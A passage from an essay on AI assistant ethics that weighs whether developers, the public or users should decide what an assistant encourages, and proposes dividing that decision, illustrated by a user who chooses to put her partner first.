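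Laukkonen and colleagues accept that people's preferences change and that relationships and institutions help form their identities, so it is hard to treat the aim a user writes as purely her own. But a developer who rejected her aim because it was deferential would be imposing a substantive account of autonomy on her, and on the religious user who had thought about her commitment for years.

Letting the public decide wouldn't necessarily help. Laukkonen and colleagues discuss drawing a system's principles from public deliberation, and they want communities to be able to adapt systems to their own values. Wide consultation could reveal objections a developer had missed. But people tend to see the choices they approve of as more authentic, so a public that expects women to follow their partners might choose an account on which the user has nothing to reconsider. If her own community adapts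 the system, the people who taught her to defer may set its aims.

A more workable arrangement divides the decision among the public, users and the developer. The public, through law, could set limits that no developer or user can remove, such as a ban on deceiving users about serious risks. Within those limits, users would choose what the assistant encourages, and the developer would be responsible for ensuring that the choice is really theirs. The developer could ask a user about her aims in private, let her change them at any time without giving a reason, and have the assistant ask again after six months. If she told the assistant to help her put her partner first, it would do so, but it would still tell her that she could keep her job and work remotely, and it would not call her selfish for wanting to do so.
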